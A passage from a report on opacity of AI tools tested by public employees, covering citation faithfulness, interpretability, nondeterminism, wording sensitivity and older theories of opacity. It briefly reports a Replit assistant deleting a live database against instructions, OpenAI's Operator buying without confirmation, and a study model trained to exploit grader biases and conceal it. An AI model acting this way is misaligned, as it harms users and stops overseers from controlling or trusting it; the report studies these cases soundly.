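The second term is zero for a relevant document that the model had not cited. Taking out the planted words restores the original input, and the model reproduces its original answer because it is set to pick the most likely word each time. If a citation anywhere in the answer counts, the second term is 100% for a document that the model had already cited elsewhere in its answer, since the experimenters chose the document because it was cited. A raw rate of 80 or 90% is then no evidence that the planted words had an effect. This gives some reason to distrust the earlier 55%,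 though Wallat and colleagues scored their cases differently.

After establishing the baseline, Khan and Bhuyan tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. Planting words in another passage moved the citation to that passage for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of cited sentences on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the researchers copied four words of this answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead, although it still had the article on Ledger.

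Rewarding a model for correct answers doesn't seem to fix this. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other teams had trained from the same model with such rewards. None cited more faithfully, and one did slightly worse, though the experiment was too small to reliably detect an improvement of less than about seven percentage points.

Khan and Bhuyan admit that their result allows another reading. Once the words are in the cartoon summary, a model that cites it is arguably following the instruction to answer from the passages. They have not checked by hand how often this reading fits. The test does show that wording alone can lead a model to cite a passage, but it doesn't show where the answer itself came from.

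That is enough to mislead the specialist. A new circular often repeats the rule it replaces, for example by stating that the former three-month limit no longer applies. An assistant that answers "three months" could cite that passage because the words match, and she would see last month's date next to the wrong answer. She would notice the mistake if she opened the document.

The employee only needs a correct citation for the letter she is about to send. If the circular gives one month, then one month is right, however the draft was produced. Faithfulness matters for later cases, because if the model took "one month" from its weights and merely attached the circular, she has no reason to expect it to follow a new circular when its weights contain only the old rule.

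### What researchers can read inside a model

Tracing how a model added 36 + 59 shows that, with enough effort, researchers can find reasons of a sort inside a model. Because single neurons are hard to interpret, Lindsey and colleagues trained a replacement model that approximates the original with 30 million "features". Many of these respond to something a person can name, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "it". For a given prompt, the researchers draw a graph of which features influenced which others on the way to the answer, then test the graph by interfering with the original model.

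For example, Claude answered "Austin" when given an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph suggested that the model had gone from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This result is much stronger evidence of how the model reached its answer than any explanation from the model, because changing the supposed cause changed the answer in the predicted way.

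The method can also uncover influences that don't show in a model's answers. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that researchers had trained to exploit known biases in the system that graded it, and not to disclose this. They found a feature for those biases that was active in all 100 short conversations they tried. The model had also developed habits that nobody had trained directly, such as ending a poem with a verse about the poem itself. Suppressing the bias features made such verses much less likely.

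Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are successes. The replacement model is only an approximation, with gaps that nobody can interpret. The examples are short, and in the unfaithful reasoning cases the researchers already had a clear guess about what they would find. These results date from March 2025, and the tools have probably improved since.

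Language models move information from one part of a text to another by a mechanism called attention, and this method takes the attention patterns as given. Lindsey and colleagues could therefore show that Claude had worked backwards from the user's suggested answer, but not why it had drawn on that suggestion. The same limit applies to the specialist's question of why the model used the old circular and not the new one.

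She couldn't run such an analysis anyway. It requires a specially trained replacement model, people who can spend hours labelling features, and access to the model's internal activity, which stays on the vendor's servers. An agency that runs an open model on its own computers has that access but seldom has people to do the labelling.

Some easier measures help. The specialist can ask again in a new conversation without mentioning three months. If the answer changes every time she leaves the number out, she has good evidence that her wording influenced it, whatever explanation the assistant gives. When a rule is simple enough, the agency can have an ordinary program apply it instead of the model. The model could turn her question into an application date and a type of benefit, and the program could look up the limit. The rule in the program would then be a faithful explanation of the result.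 Young describes similar research in which a model translates a question into code and the code computes the answer. This works for backdating limits, but hardly for judging whether a tenant had a good reason to apply late.

### Whether an official needs the system's reasons

All this matters more in a public office than in most other workplaces because the law requires officials to give reasons. Finland's Administrative Procedure Act, for example, requires a decision to state which circumstances and evidence influenced it and which provisions the authority applied. An applicant needs the reasons to judge whether an appeal is worthwhile, and a court needs them to review the decision. A simple argument leads from this duty to a demand for interpretable tools:

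1. Public decisions must be justified.
2. An official can justify only what she understands.
3. So an official who uses an AI output in a decision must understand the output.

The argument is persuasive partly because "understand" can mean two things. The specialist may understand what the output claims and whether the law supports it, or why the system produced it. The second premise is true if "understand" has the first meaning. To justify a payment for one month, she has to understand the rule on backdating. That doesn't mean she must know what happened inside the model, just as she doesn't need to know why a colleague remembered the right paragraph.

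The first objection is likewise that she can supply her own reasons by checking the law. If she opens the new circular, finds the limit and applies it to the applicant's dates, she can fully justify her letter without relying on the assistant. I think this objection holds for questions with a definite answer in an accessible text, where the tool's opacity means only that she has to spend time checking.

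The objection is weaker where the law leaves room for judgment. Suppose the agency has overpaid the applicant and the specialist must decide whether recovering the money would be unreasonable. She could make a good case for either answer. If the assistant suggests full recovery and she looks for reasons to support it, she will find some, and all of them may be legally sound. But the suggestion may have swayed her decision, and her letter won't mention it. Her reasons would then be plausible but unfaithful, like a citation that a model attaches to an answer it has already produced. The Finnish Act requires her to state the circumstances that influenced the decision, not just circumstances that could support it. She can reduce the risk by forming her own view before she reads the assistant's suggestion.

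### Deferring to experts

The other objection is that people constantly rely on reasoning they can't follow. Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, observes that laypeople responsibly defer to doctors, structural engineers and weather forecasters, often when much is at stake. A patient would need something like medical training to follow a doctor's reasoning fully. Ross suggests that this relationship between laypeople and experts could serve as a blueprint for the ethical use of opaque AI. In her view, people demand transparency mainly to find out whether a system is trustworthy, so opacity may be acceptable if they can establish this by other means.

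Ross relates this to a dispute about double standards. Zerilli and colleagues argue that much proposed regulation would hold AI to a higher standard of transparency than people normally meet, and higher than necessary. Günther and Kasirzadeh reply that a higher standard for AI is appropriate. Ross also discusses the philosopher Scott Robbins, who would keep opaque AI out of morally sensitive decisions because nobody can make sure that such decisions don't rest on improper considerations. For example, a model that never receives an applicant's ethnicity might still use her postcode as a substitute.

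The comparison with experts gives good reason to think that relying on an opaque source isn't always irresponsible. It gives less support to a tester, because deference to an expert depends on checks and a track record that she doesn't yet have for the assistant. When a doctor gives a statement on an applicant's capacity for work, the specialist may not follow the medical reasoning, but another doctor can. The applicant can ask for a second opinion, and the doctor can lose their licence. With very complex models, as Ross herself notes, perhaps nobody understands how each piece of data contributed to the result. A forecaster also has a long record of forecasts that anyone can compare with the weather. An assistant on trial has no such record for this agency's guidance, and the trial is supposed to help create one.

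Doctors may also give neat explanations that don't match how they reached a diagnosis. The specialist's trust in the doctor never depended on a perfectly faithful account, so it would be unfair to demand one only from software. But trust in the software must then rest on other grounds, which a new tool lacks.

### Omissions in summaries

Both objections depend on the specialist having something in front of her to check or trust. Summaries are harder because they can omit what she would need to check. Suppose she asks the assistant to summarise a 60-page file before she decides whether an applicant had a good reason for applying late. A letter on page 43 mentions that the applicant was in hospital during the week of the deadline. The summary leaves this out, though every sentence in it is true and supported by the page it cites.

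She checks the summary line by line and finds no error, because she can't see what was left out. She can't supply her own reasons from the law either. She knows that illness can excuse a late application, but she doesn't know that this applicant was ill. She could discover the omission by reading all 60 pages, but that would make the summary unnecessary.

The argument for understanding the system is somewhat stronger here. If she knew why the model included some facts and left out others, for instance that it favoured the opening pages or the agency's own forms, she would know where to look for omissions. The explanations available to her don't help much with this. Citations are attached only to sentences that appear in the summary, and she couldn't ask why it leaves out the hospital stay unless she already knew about it.

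She can ask specific questions, such as whether anything in the file mentions illness, a death in the family or a problem with the post. A list of the facts that usually matter under the rule would catch many common omissions. It would miss unusual circumstances that nobody put on the list, and an official reads the whole file partly to find those.

A colleague can also omit the hospital letter, and the specialist can't inspect the colleague's brain any more than the model's weights. But the specialist has some idea what a trained colleague looks for in a file, and can learn what that colleague tends to miss by working with her. The specialist lacks comparable knowledge of the assistant's omissions, but doesn't necessarily need to see inside the model to get it. Ross's point about trustworthiness applies here. If staff read a sample of files in full and recorded what the summaries left out,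 the agency would learn how often the tool drops a fact that could change a decision, and perhaps which sorts of fact it drops. The work is slow, and the agency would have to repeat it whenever the vendor replaced the model.

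## Operational opacity, or not being able to make it work reliably

The claims specialist rewords her question about backdated housing allowance, leaving out "three months", and gets the right answer, one month. She saves the wording and pastes it in the next morning for another applicant. As far as she knows, she has done nothing differently, but the assistant answers "three months" again.

Operational opacity means that a public employee testing an AI tool can't predict how her wording, settings or attached files will change the result. She also can't tell when to stop trying, because after five failed attempts she doesn't know whether a sixth wording would work or the tool can't do the task at all.

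Whole projects can also be hard to stop. In the Finnish guidance project, Choroszewicz and Rannisto found that as the tool kept falling short, responsibility for making it work shifted from the tool's outputs to the organisation around it, including users' prompts, their training and the format of the documents. Several times, people also expected newer language models to solve the problems, but the problems remained. Choroszewicz and Rannisto argue that when nobody can say why a system fails, it is hard to know what would count as a decisive reason to stop.

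### Why unreliable does not mean opaque

Suppose scanning software misreads one handwritten form in twenty, and no setting changes that rate. The software is unreliable, but if the rate stays the same and the employee knows it, she can plan for its errors by checking every form or using the software only where a misreading does little harm.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure consistency separately from accuracy. They run each task several times and record the share of successes, *p*. The task's consistency score is (2*p* − 1)², and the overall score is the average across tasks. A task scores 1 if the system always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

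Two assistants might each answer 80% of an agency's questions correctly. The first always fails on questions about self-employed applicants, which make up a fifth of the total, and always succeeds on the rest, so it scores 1. The second has an 80% chance of success on every question and scores 0.36. Once someone notices the first assistant's pattern, testers can work with it by not using it for questions about self-employed applicants. Until then, it may seem as erratic as the second.

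### Variation between identical requests

The software usually picks each word or word fragment at random, according to the probabilities the model assigns, which is called sampling. If the model gives "one" a probability of 0.55 and "three" 0.45 after "The agency can pay for up to", two identical requests will produce different limits about half the time (2 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.495).

A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero, the software always takes the most probable fragment. Office assistants rarely let users change this setting, and changing it does nothing in some models. For example, *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) quotes DeepSeek's documentation for its reasoning model, which states that setting the temperature "will not trigger an error but will also have no effect".

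Answers can vary even when the temperature is set to zero and the model applies that setting. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change the sum. Adding 0.1 to a huge number and then subtracting the huge number gives 0, but cancelling the huge numbers first gives 0.1. A provider's server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects the order of the sums. The specialist's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. *M-GATE* (2026) explains that the differences are occasionally large enough to change which of two closely matched words ranks higher, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

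Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times through a large open model at temperature zero. According to *GYROval* (2026), the model produced 80 different answers. After the engineers changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the model's arithmetic, all 1,000 answers were identical.

Many such differences are harmless. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) ran programming requests 50 times each on four leading models. For one request, Claude Haiku 4.5 produced six versions that differed only in details such as spacing, comments and variable names. The specialist can likewise accept two differently worded letters if both give the right limit.

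Rabanser and colleagues looked at whether the task itself succeeded. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, as agents that could use tools such as a web browser or a database to carry out tasks in several steps. Each agent attempted each of 165 general office and research tasks and 26 customer service tasks five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. Consistency was low for all 15 models, and agents often failed a task they had solved on another run. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. These tasks take more steps than a question about backdating, so an office assistant that only answers questions may well do better.

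### Ten identical CVs

Privacy International's *Humanless Resources* shows such variation as a user would see it. In January and February 2026, the British campaign group tested two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, which score how well applicants fit a job. It set up ten identical listings for a technologist and ten candidates with the same CV, and sent one candidate to each listing. It did the same for a legal officer.

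On Talenteria, the legal officer's CV scored from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10, and the technologist's from 1.9 to 3.3. Manatal gave eight of the ten technologists the same score, 28%, and the other two different scores. A CV written by ChatGPT got both 55% and 78% on Manatal. In Talenteria's video interviews with a synthetic interviewer, the same scripted answers for the legal officer job scored between 4.9 and 6.0.

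Privacy International then told Talenteria to reject anyone who scored below 6. Two technologists who scored 2.83 went into the reject folder, but others with the same score did not. The platform left three legal officers unsorted, including one who had scored 7. The fault probably lay in the software around the model, since comparing a score with a fixed threshold is simple arithmetic that needs no sampling.

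The clearest example of operational opacity came when the testers added a requirement for proficiency in one of the United Nations' official languages. A candidate's score on Manatal rose from 60% to 70%, although the CV listed no language qualifications. Perhaps a CV in English was enough to meet the requirement. The platform gave no explanation, so a recruiter could not predict how adding another requirement would affect the score.

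Ten applications per job are enough to show that scores vary, but too few to estimate how often a candidate would fall on the wrong side of a threshold. The testers used free trial accounts, and Manatal described its AI features as a beta version. Talenteria replied that it had since updated its models and scoring, and that recruiters could now override a score.

### Sensitivity to wording

Every word of a request enters the model's computation, so rewording that would make no difference to a colleague can alter the probabilities of the next words. It can also change which passages the search finds. For example, "How far back can we pay?" and "What is the backdating limit?" may bring up different passages.

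*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) compared repeated requests with reworded ones at temperature zero. It used two small models from 2024, so its figures may not hold for current assistants.

| Model | Distinct outputs, identical requests | Distinct outputs, reworded requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 24% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9% | 27% |

Rewording therefore added 33 percentage points for one model and 18 for the other. The first column matters as much as the second, because a tester who changes a word and gets a new answer might have got a new answer without the change. In an example from *LLMbench* (2026), the output shared only 33% of its words with the original after a full stop was added to the prompt, but sampling may account for much of the difference.

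Rewording a task doesn't necessarily make the answer worse. To measure how rewording affects accuracy, Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task and divided the agents' accuracy on the paraphrases by their accuracy on the original wording. This ratio varied considerably between models and was modestly better in the latest ones. An agency could therefore reduce sensitivity to wording somewhat by choosing a different model, but an individual tester normally can't do this.

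### Unannounced changes

Most AI office assistants run on the vendor's servers, so the vendor can replace the model, edit its hidden instructions or adjust the search overnight without changing anything on the tester's screen. For example, a new instruction to keep answers short might make the assistant leave out an exception it used to mention. The tester would see that her saved prompt no longer worked, but not that the vendor had changed the assistant.

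Evidence of how often this happens in office tools comes largely from vendors' statements. Talenteria told Privacy International that it releases a new version about once a month, sometimes with a new model or new scoring logic. It said it had switched from a GPT-4-generation OpenAI model to GPT-5 since the test. These statements don't show how much any one update changed the scores, or whether Talenteria notified customers.

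Bossola, the chief technology officer of a software security firm, warns in *When AI gets it wrong* that a council may first encounter AI through an update to software it already uses. He wants security managers to know what has changed before staff start to depend on it.

Such changes are hard to detect because the assistant's answers to identical requests vary. Suppose it has an 80% chance of answering a question correctly. A tester who asks once before an update and once after will see a right answer followed by a wrong one 16% of the time, even if the update changed nothing. If she asks 20 times, she should get about 16 right answers. Getting only eight would be strong evidence of a change, because a result that bad would otherwise occur about once in 10,000 such tests. An IT department can automate this kind of test, but a caseworker doesn't have time to ask every question 20 times.

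### Connections to other software

An assistant may also depend on connections to the user's mailbox, calendar and case system, which, like search permissions, can differ between employees. A colleague might share a prompt that finds an applicant's latest email and drafts a reply. It works for her because her account includes the team's shared mailbox. The specialist's account doesn't, so the same prompt finds an older message or nothing. Regional settings can cause errors that are harder to notice, since 03/04 is 3 April in one format and 4 March in another.

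Rabanser and colleagues tested part of this problem. In one condition, they made connections to other software fail with a 20% probability, for instance through login errors. In another, they changed field names and the format of dates and responses. Most models did nearly as well as under normal conditions and, oddly, coped better with technical faults than with harmless rewording.

This suggests that a renamed field will seldom cause a recent model to fail. But the experiment didn't compare users with different permissions, and a model can't compensate for lacking access to a mailbox. The specialist and her colleague could spend an afternoon comparing prompts when the difference comes from an account setting that only the IT department can see.

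### When the tool acts

So far, the specialist has been able to throw away a bad answer. But some assistants can also send emails, move files or edit records, so trial and error with them has consequences. If she runs the same sending request three times, the applicant may get three letters.

The order of steps also starts to matter. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents chose similar types of action from run to run, but the order of those actions varied more. This variation makes little difference to a draft. But an assistant that sends a decision before correcting the application date in the record may send the wrong decision, even if every step succeeds.

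*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) describes the same difference in a military setting. If an opaque system flags an unarmed person as a threat, someone who reviews the video can see the mistake and disregard the flag. If the system controls a weapon, there may be nobody who can stop it. An AI office assistant that acts alone does far less harm, but the employee still loses the chance to catch an error she couldn't have predicted. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable if it works alone.

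In the customer service tasks, wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violations. The newest models broke the rules much less often, and serious violations were rare. A benefits agency would still worry about the remaining errors because it constantly makes payments.

An instruction to the model is a weak safeguard. Rabanser and colleagues cite an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Restricting the account's permissions is a stronger safeguard because it doesn't depend on the model following an instruction. If the assistant's account can't delete records, the specialist doesn't need to predict whether some wording might lead the assistant to try.

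### Is this only a lack of skill?

An obvious objection is that beginners find every tool unpredictable, so operational opacity is just inexperience that a good course would fix. A new employee, for example, may think the agency's case system is erratic until someone shows her which field to fill in first.

Training can help to some extent. Testers can learn to state the date of an application, attach the right circular, split up a long task and avoid suggesting an answer. Research on public administration often recommends training. In *AI-augmented government transformation*, Tangi, Rodriguez Müller and Janssen (2025) cite work that calls for better digital literacy and for training that supports a culture of innovation, but they add that much of this research concentrates on individuals and that there has been relatively little discussion of how to redesign organisations.

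People may not learn these tools mainly through formal courses. *Beyond Training* (2025), a small study of AI use in industry, found that no participant had relied mainly on formal training. Eight learned mostly by trial and error and six mostly from their peers. The participants may never have had a good course, so this doesn't prove that courses fail.

Trial and error works best when the same action has the same effect. A new employee can learn the case system this way because filling in a given field does the same thing every time. With a generative AI tool, a tester may add "check carefully" to her prompt, get a better answer by chance and pass the phrase on to the whole office. Even a phrase that did help may stop working if the vendor changes the model. Choroszewicz counts the trial-and-error learning left to users as one of the mechanisms that expose testers to blame.

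Wood and Rebera offer a better version of the objection. They argue that people can use opaque systems responsibly without mastering them, if they have good practical judgment and at least a minimum of knowledge of how the systems work. The person reviewing the video needs to recognise that someone is unarmed, and an experienced claims specialist may sense that three months is wrong. Training in her field therefore helps her reject bad outputs, but it doesn't help her get good ones. Wood and Rebera also note that judgment may be a finite resource, so an assistant that requires it for every sentence will wear her out.

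The objection thus holds for some of the causes and fails for others:

| Cause | What a trained tester can do | What needs the vendor or the IT department |
|---|---|---|
| Variation between identical requests | Repeat important questions and treat disagreement as a warning | Making outputs reproducible |
| Sensitivity to wording | Give full details and avoid leading questions | Choosing a less sensitive model, improving the search |
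| Unannounced changes | Report that a familiar request has stopped working | Fixing the version, announcing changes |
| Connections that differ by user | Compare results with a colleague | Aligning accounts, permissions and settings |

Training can also teach her when to give up. A rule such as "after two failed attempts, open the circular" limits the time she loses, even if she never learns why the attempts failed.

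### Remedies

The agency can ask the vendor to keep a fixed, dated version of the model available during the trial. This helps only if the hidden instructions and the search also stay fixed. Vendors eventually withdraw old versions, and until then the agency goes without improvements. Running an open model on its own computers gives the agency more control, but a small agency may not have the staff for it. Lawarée and Chanut (2025), in *L’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle dans les organisations publiques*, describe how the University of Rennes took this approach, combining local infrastructure for several models with training and rules for use.

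A fixed version can still give different answers to the same question. Providers can remove this variation too, but doing so slows the system down. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for its software, compared with the 61.5% that Thinking Machines Lab had reported. But as *GYROval* points out, a reproducible output isn't necessarily a valid one. If the right answer is "one" and the model gives "three" a probability of 0.55 and "one" 0.45, a system that always takes the likelier word will be wrong every time. The specialist could also no longer discover, by asking twice, that the model had been almost as likely to give the other answer. Reproducible outputs are more useful to the IT department, which can change one thing at a time and see what difference it makes.

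An agency's contract can easily require notice whenever the model changes. Notice alone only makes testers nervous, but it becomes useful if the agency keeps a set of questions with known answers and runs them several times after each change.

Testers can use the same questions to test prompt templates, which are ready-made requests with blanks for details such as the application date and the type of benefit. With a template, testers don't each have to search for a good wording. They need to run each template several times on many cases, because one colleague's success may be luck. Someone also needs to be responsible for testing the template again when the model changes, or it will become outdated.

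Logs record the request, the model version, the retrieved passages and any actions the tool took. They rarely help the specialist while the applicant is waiting. Afterwards, the agency can use them to check whether her colleague's account searched a different mailbox, or whether the model or the filter left a candidate with a score of 7 unsorted. If the tool takes actions, the agency also needs the logs to find out what to undo. Logs of benefit cases contain sensitive personal data, so the agency has to restrict who can read them.

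The most dependable remedy is probably to give the tool a narrower task. Rabanser and colleagues found that two years of new models brought moderate gains in reliability on the customer service tasks but hardly any on the more open-ended ones. They suggest that structure makes consistent behaviour easier, though the two sets of tasks also differ in other ways. If an assistant only fills in a standard letter from fields the specialist has checked, she has few choices of wording to make and the model has few ways to go wrong. Such an assistant is also much less impressive than one that can answer any question, and that breadth may be why the agency wanted a generative AI tool.

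## Whether the three kinds are distinct

An assistant that only fills in a standard letter from checked fields reduces all three kinds of opacity for the claims specialist. Since one remedy helps with all three, they may be a single problem.

The three kinds of opacity are distinct if a person can face each one without the others. For example, one clear case of a person facing only epistemic opacity would show that it does not always bring interpretative opacity with it. The test applies only to the working definitions, not to the boundaries Choroszewicz may have had in mind.

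### Cases with one kind only

A housing office might use a printed formula to decide which tenants to offer debt advice. A tenant gets two points for each missed payment and three for having moved within the past year, so someone with two missed payments and a recent move scores 2 × 2 + 3 = 7. The clerk can explain that score and predict that it would be 4 without the move. But the consultant who derived the points from old tenancy records never disclosed the records, so the clerk doesn't know which years or estates they cover. She faces epistemic opacity, but apparently not interpretative or operational opacity.

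The formula fully explains why this tenant scored 7, but not why a recent move counts for three points and not one. The clerk can't answer that without the hidden records, so a sceptic might say that interpretative opacity has returned. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, points out that a machine learning system has at least two algorithms, the one that guides the learning and the one that the system learns. The clerk knows everything about the learned formula and nothing about how the consultant arrived at it. The records would help the clerk judge whether three points is a sensible weight, which is a separate question from why the tenant got that score.

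Governments use formulas of this sort. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) calls them glass-box systems, which learn their rules from data but let experts inspect those rules. Its example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which a county in Pennsylvania uses to score the risk of child abuse or neglect from 1 to 20. The tool uses logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, and auditors can read the weights. A county that published such weights but withheld the records behind them would be a clear real example.

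COMPAS, which estimates for American courts how likely a defendant is to reoffend, is hard to classify. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, describes it as a statistical model that any reviewer with statistical training could assess if given access. But the company treats the method as a trade secret, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court could not verify it. Because the formula itself is secret, the system has interpretative opacity even though it isn't inherently hard to understand.

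Interpretative opacity can occur alone. Suppose an agency trains a small neural network to sort incoming letters. The training data are 50,000 letters from the agency's own archive, and any employee can look up which ones were used. The IT department keeps the version fixed, and the same letter always goes to the same tray. A year of checks has shown that the network misfiles about 2% of letters, mostly appeals that never use the word "appeal". An employee can plan for that, but she can't tell why a letter about a broken boiler went to the appeals team.

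Amazon's abandoned system for screening CVs is a roughly similar real case. The company trained it on ten years of CVs, and it came to penalise applications that mentioned women's colleges or sports. According to Rystrøm and colleagues, an auditor could not have found this bias in any single rule. Knowing where the data came from was not enough to understand how the network scored applications.

The letter sorter separates epistemic from interpretative opacity less cleanly than it seems to, because the employee knows what the network received in training but not what it retained. This hardly matters for sorting, since the letter itself contains nearly everything the network needs, but it matters a great deal for a language model that answers from its weights. Nobody can list what such a model has retained, and anyone who could find the one-month limit in the weights would already understand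 much of how the model produces its answers. No case cleanly separates the two kinds of opacity in such a model, and the distinction mostly disappears. Retrieval restores it, because the specialist can read a retrieved passage without understanding any of the computation.

Operational opacity can occur even when a tool's rules are transparent. A benefits calculator might apply published rules and print, after every run, the inputs it used and the paragraph it applied. The caseworker can then explain any result. But she can't predict what a click will do, because on some screens entering the application date clears the income field, and "Confirm" either saves the case or opens a new one, depending on which tab she visited first.

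The example depends on the printout. Without it she might not notice that the calculator had used an income of zero, and then she wouldn't know why it had refused the claim either. The situation is also unlikely to last, because the clicks follow a fixed logic that somebody in the office will eventually work out. And the interface has to be unpredictable, since a form with 40 fields, each with a known effect, would only slow her down.

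Actual rule systems are often harder to follow than this calculator. Rystrøm and colleagues mention the platforms that Florida, Texas and California use to decide who is eligible for benefits. Programmers wrote the rules, and the platforms' failures typically came from incorrectly coded rules. When thousands of rules interact, a caseworker may be unable to explain a result even if the agency has published every rule.

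### How one kind leads to another

None of the three kinds of opacity entails another, except where the information sits in a model's weights, but in practice they tend to occur together. In *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, Greif finds the same pattern in two other situations. A person may not see how a model operates, or may not see how it relates to the thing it models. Greif writes that these situations are often, but not necessarily, connected.

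In the claims specialist's work, each kind of opacity contributes to another. If she doesn't know whether the collection includes the new circular, she can't tell whether the model disregarded it or never received it, so she can't explain the answer. Without an explanation, she doesn't know whether to reword her question or phone the unit that maintains the collection. And because she can't predict how rewording will affect the answer, she still can't conclude from failed attempts that the circular is missing.

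The three kinds of opacity cluster partly because agencies buy these tools from outside providers. Rystrøm and colleagues distinguish general-purpose systems, such as language models, from other networks that nobody can inspect. An agency typically trains an ordinary network itself, for one task and on data it controls. A general-purpose model comes from an outside provider, who chose the data, designed the model and decides when to change it. An agency that buys one therefore loses both its view of the data and its control over the tool's behaviour. Rystrøm and colleagues add that it becomes hard to tell whether a bad outcome stems from the training data, the model's design or the way people prompt it. These possible causes correspond fairly closely to the three kinds of opacity. The agency with its own letter sorter avoids much of this clustering.

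### Diagnosing the wrong answer

If the three kinds of opacity are distinct, a different test should reduce each one. The specialist can try this on the answer "three months" by changing one thing at a time. She needs a test account and a colleague in IT who can edit a copy of the document collection. She also needs to know that the correct limit is one month. In ordinary work she often won't know the correct answer, so she can run this diagnosis only on errors that somebody has already noticed.

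She starts by sending the unchanged request 20 times, each in a new conversation. If 11 answers are wrong and nine are right, a single right answer after a later change is little evidence that the change helped, because she had a 45% chance of getting one anyway.

Next she checks whether the new circular is in the index. She pastes the new rule into her request and sends the request 20 times. The pasted text reaches the model regardless of what the collection contains or what the search finds.

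The last test concerns the retrieved passages. Her colleague could remove the old circular, but that might move the new one to the top of the text the model receives, which alone could change the answer. It is better to leave the old circular in place and change its "three months" to "five months". No rule on backdating mentions five months, so if the assistant now answers "five", the number almost certainly came from the altered passage. They have to make this change in the copy, or a colleague with a real applicant may get the invented limit.

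The results in this table are invented. Each row is a different possible outcome, and the middle columns show how many of the 20 answers gave each limit.

| New circular in index? | Unchanged request | New rule pasted in | Old circular altered to "five" | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | three: 20 | one: 20 | five: 20 | The collection lacks the new circular |
| Yes | three: 20 | one: 20 | five: 20 | The search misses the new circular |
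| Yes | three: 20 | three: 17, one: 3 | five: 19, one: 1 | The model favours the old passage even when it has the new rule |
| Yes | three: 20 | three: 16, one: 4 | three: 20 | "Three" comes from her wording or the model's weights |
| Yes | three: 11, one: 9 | one: 20 | five: 10, one: 10 | The model has both rules and is about equally likely to use either |

The top two rows differ only in the index check. She can't tell a missing document from a poor search by questioning the assistant, so she has to look at the collection itself.

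The altered passage, by contrast, shows her which text the number came from, which reduces interpretative opacity. The pasted rule is something she can use the next day. If it works 20 times out of 20, she can paste it into every request about backdating without ever learning why the assistant went wrong. That would remove most of the operational opacity for this question but leave the interpretative opacity. So one kind can be reduced without the other within a single generative AI tool, not only in specially constructed examples.

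The procedure leaves much unsettled. Twenty runs is a small sample. If a request produces the right answer 14% of the time, about one in 20 such samples will contain only wrong answers. When the answer stays "three" after the passage changes, she needs another test with neutral wording to separate the influence of her question from that of the weights. Even after she traces the number to the old circular, she doesn't know why the model favoured it.

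Changing one passage at a time can also miss a cause. Suppose a page of frequently asked questions repeats the three-month limit from the old circular. Altering either one alone may change nothing, because "three months" still appears in the other, so she would have to alter both. With five passages there are 2⁵ = 32 combinations of altered and unaltered passages, and running each 20 times would take 640 requests.

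An employee who finds a fault in an AI tool today can't be sure that it also caused last week's error. Schliesser compares this with air crash investigations, in which engineers work backwards from the wreckage and the flight recorder. He argues that when a language model contributes to a failure, investigators may establish that its output was at fault but still be unsure which instructions or internal states led to it, and that they have no equivalent of the flight recorder. This is a little too pessimistic for an assistant with retrieval, because a log of the retrieved passages preserves part of the evidence, though it doesn't show why the model chose one passage over another.

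Schliesser also passes on a principle from George Smith, a philosopher who worked as a specialist in turbine failures. In a crash investigation, the inability to rule out a factor can be reason enough to guard against it. The agency can likewise add the new circular, remove the old one and give testers a neutrally worded template, even if it doesn't know which of these would have prevented the error.

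### Older classifications

Philosophers and sociologists classified opacity well before public employees began testing language models, and several of them use the same terms with different meanings.

San Pedro's *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* quotes two definitions from Humphreys. A process is *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if she does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements at that time. It is *essentially* epistemically opaque to her if her nature makes it impossible for her to know them all. Humphreys was thinking of computer simulations, where the relevant elements are computational steps too numerous for anyone to examine. San Pedro adds that epistemic opacity comes in degrees and that a person can reduce the non-essential kind by learning more about the process.

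Humphreys's epistemic opacity is therefore closer to what this report calls interpretative opacity than to what it calls epistemic opacity. A reader who applies his meaning to Choroszewicz's list will look for the problem in the model's computation and may overlook an outdated index. But his concept doesn't match interpretative opacity exactly. A program that adds up ten million benefit payments is opaque in Humphreys's sense because nobody could check every addition by hand, yet any clerk understands why it gives the total it does.

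Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, raises a related objection to Humphreys's definition. If the "relevant elements" are large, such as the state of a simulated climate in a given year, a scientist can know them all. If they are single additions, there are too many to know, but it is doubtful that each is relevant. Durán and Formanek had tried to repair the definition by calling a process opaque when a person cannot access and survey all the steps of the justification for its result. Beisbart finds this too narrow as well. He proposes that a method is more opaque the harder it is for humans to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

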